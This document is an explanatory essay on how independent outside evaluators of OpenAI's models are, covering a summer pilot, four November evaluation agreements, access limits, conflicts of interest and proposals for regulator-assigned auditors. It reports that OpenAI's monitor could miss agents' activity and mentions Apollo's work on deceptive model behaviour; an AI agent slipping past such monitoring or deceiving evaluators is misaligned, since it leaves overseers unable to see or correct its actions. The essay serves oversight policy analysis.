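In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research had each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They found that the monitor could miss agents' activity. OpenAI received their 61-page report, while the public got a summary that the company had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed and hadn't verified the repairs it said it had made, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

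On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people at the company for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

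The terms are better than those of the summer pilot in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of the evaluators' work an essential part of the deal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes.

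OpenAI nevertheless keeps a great deal of control. It chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

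In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says they have far less access than employees. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, for example, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission is serious because a company can have excellent tests and still release a model that failed them. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, saying they make it easy to hide things. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had improperly shared information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees careful about what they tell an evaluator.

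Some of these limits have legitimate reasons. An evaluator who has read the source code could later work for a competitor, and four teams with unrestricted access would give thieves more accounts to steal. Those risks are arguments for supervised computers and cooling-off periods, but not for letting OpenAI pick the people an evaluator interviews.

Goodfire would fail an auditor-independence test like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, because it will help OpenAI's researchers improve training and so couldn't then certify that the training was sound. This matters less if OpenAI treats Goodfire's work as engineering help rather than an independent check. Apollo sells its own monitoring software, so the same test would bar it from assessing any company that had installed that software.

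Outside evaluators may also rely on AI to check AI systems. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. If such agents run on the developer's own models, the investigators may miss the same problems the monitor misses, even if they are otherwise independent.

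### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the checker?

Under the old system in Gujarat, the plant chose its auditor, paid it and could dismiss it. OpenAI selected its four evaluators, and it can drop one it dislikes by not renewing a short pilot. Payment matters less here than it did in Gujarat. METR has done evaluations for AI companies without charging them, but it still needed their permission to see the models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

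The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, does little to change this. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave the accord, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation.

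California legislators have considered two ways to regulate the checkers. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency that would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. This could expose a dishonest auditor, but the bill wouldn't assign auditors to companies. Under the original version of SB 813, also from 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use a certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. A developer could still pick the most lenient approved certifier, and the legal defence would give it more reason to do so.

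Companies may also help write the standards. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. These companies know more than anyone about what is technically possible, and shared standards would make evaluations easier to compare. But even a completely independent auditor can only report whether a company met the standard, and companies can easily meet a weak one.

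A system closer to Gujarat's would charge AI companies a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled fees, and let a regulator assign them from an approved list. The law would set the minimum access evaluators receive, so that they didn't have to negotiate for it, and a second team would repeat part of each assessment. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, because the draw might send specialists in one kind of test to do another, so the regulator could choose among those with the right skills. The regulator would also need enough expertise to recognise a poor assessment. A government that wanted a company's help with surveillance might prefer an evaluator who didn't look for that help.
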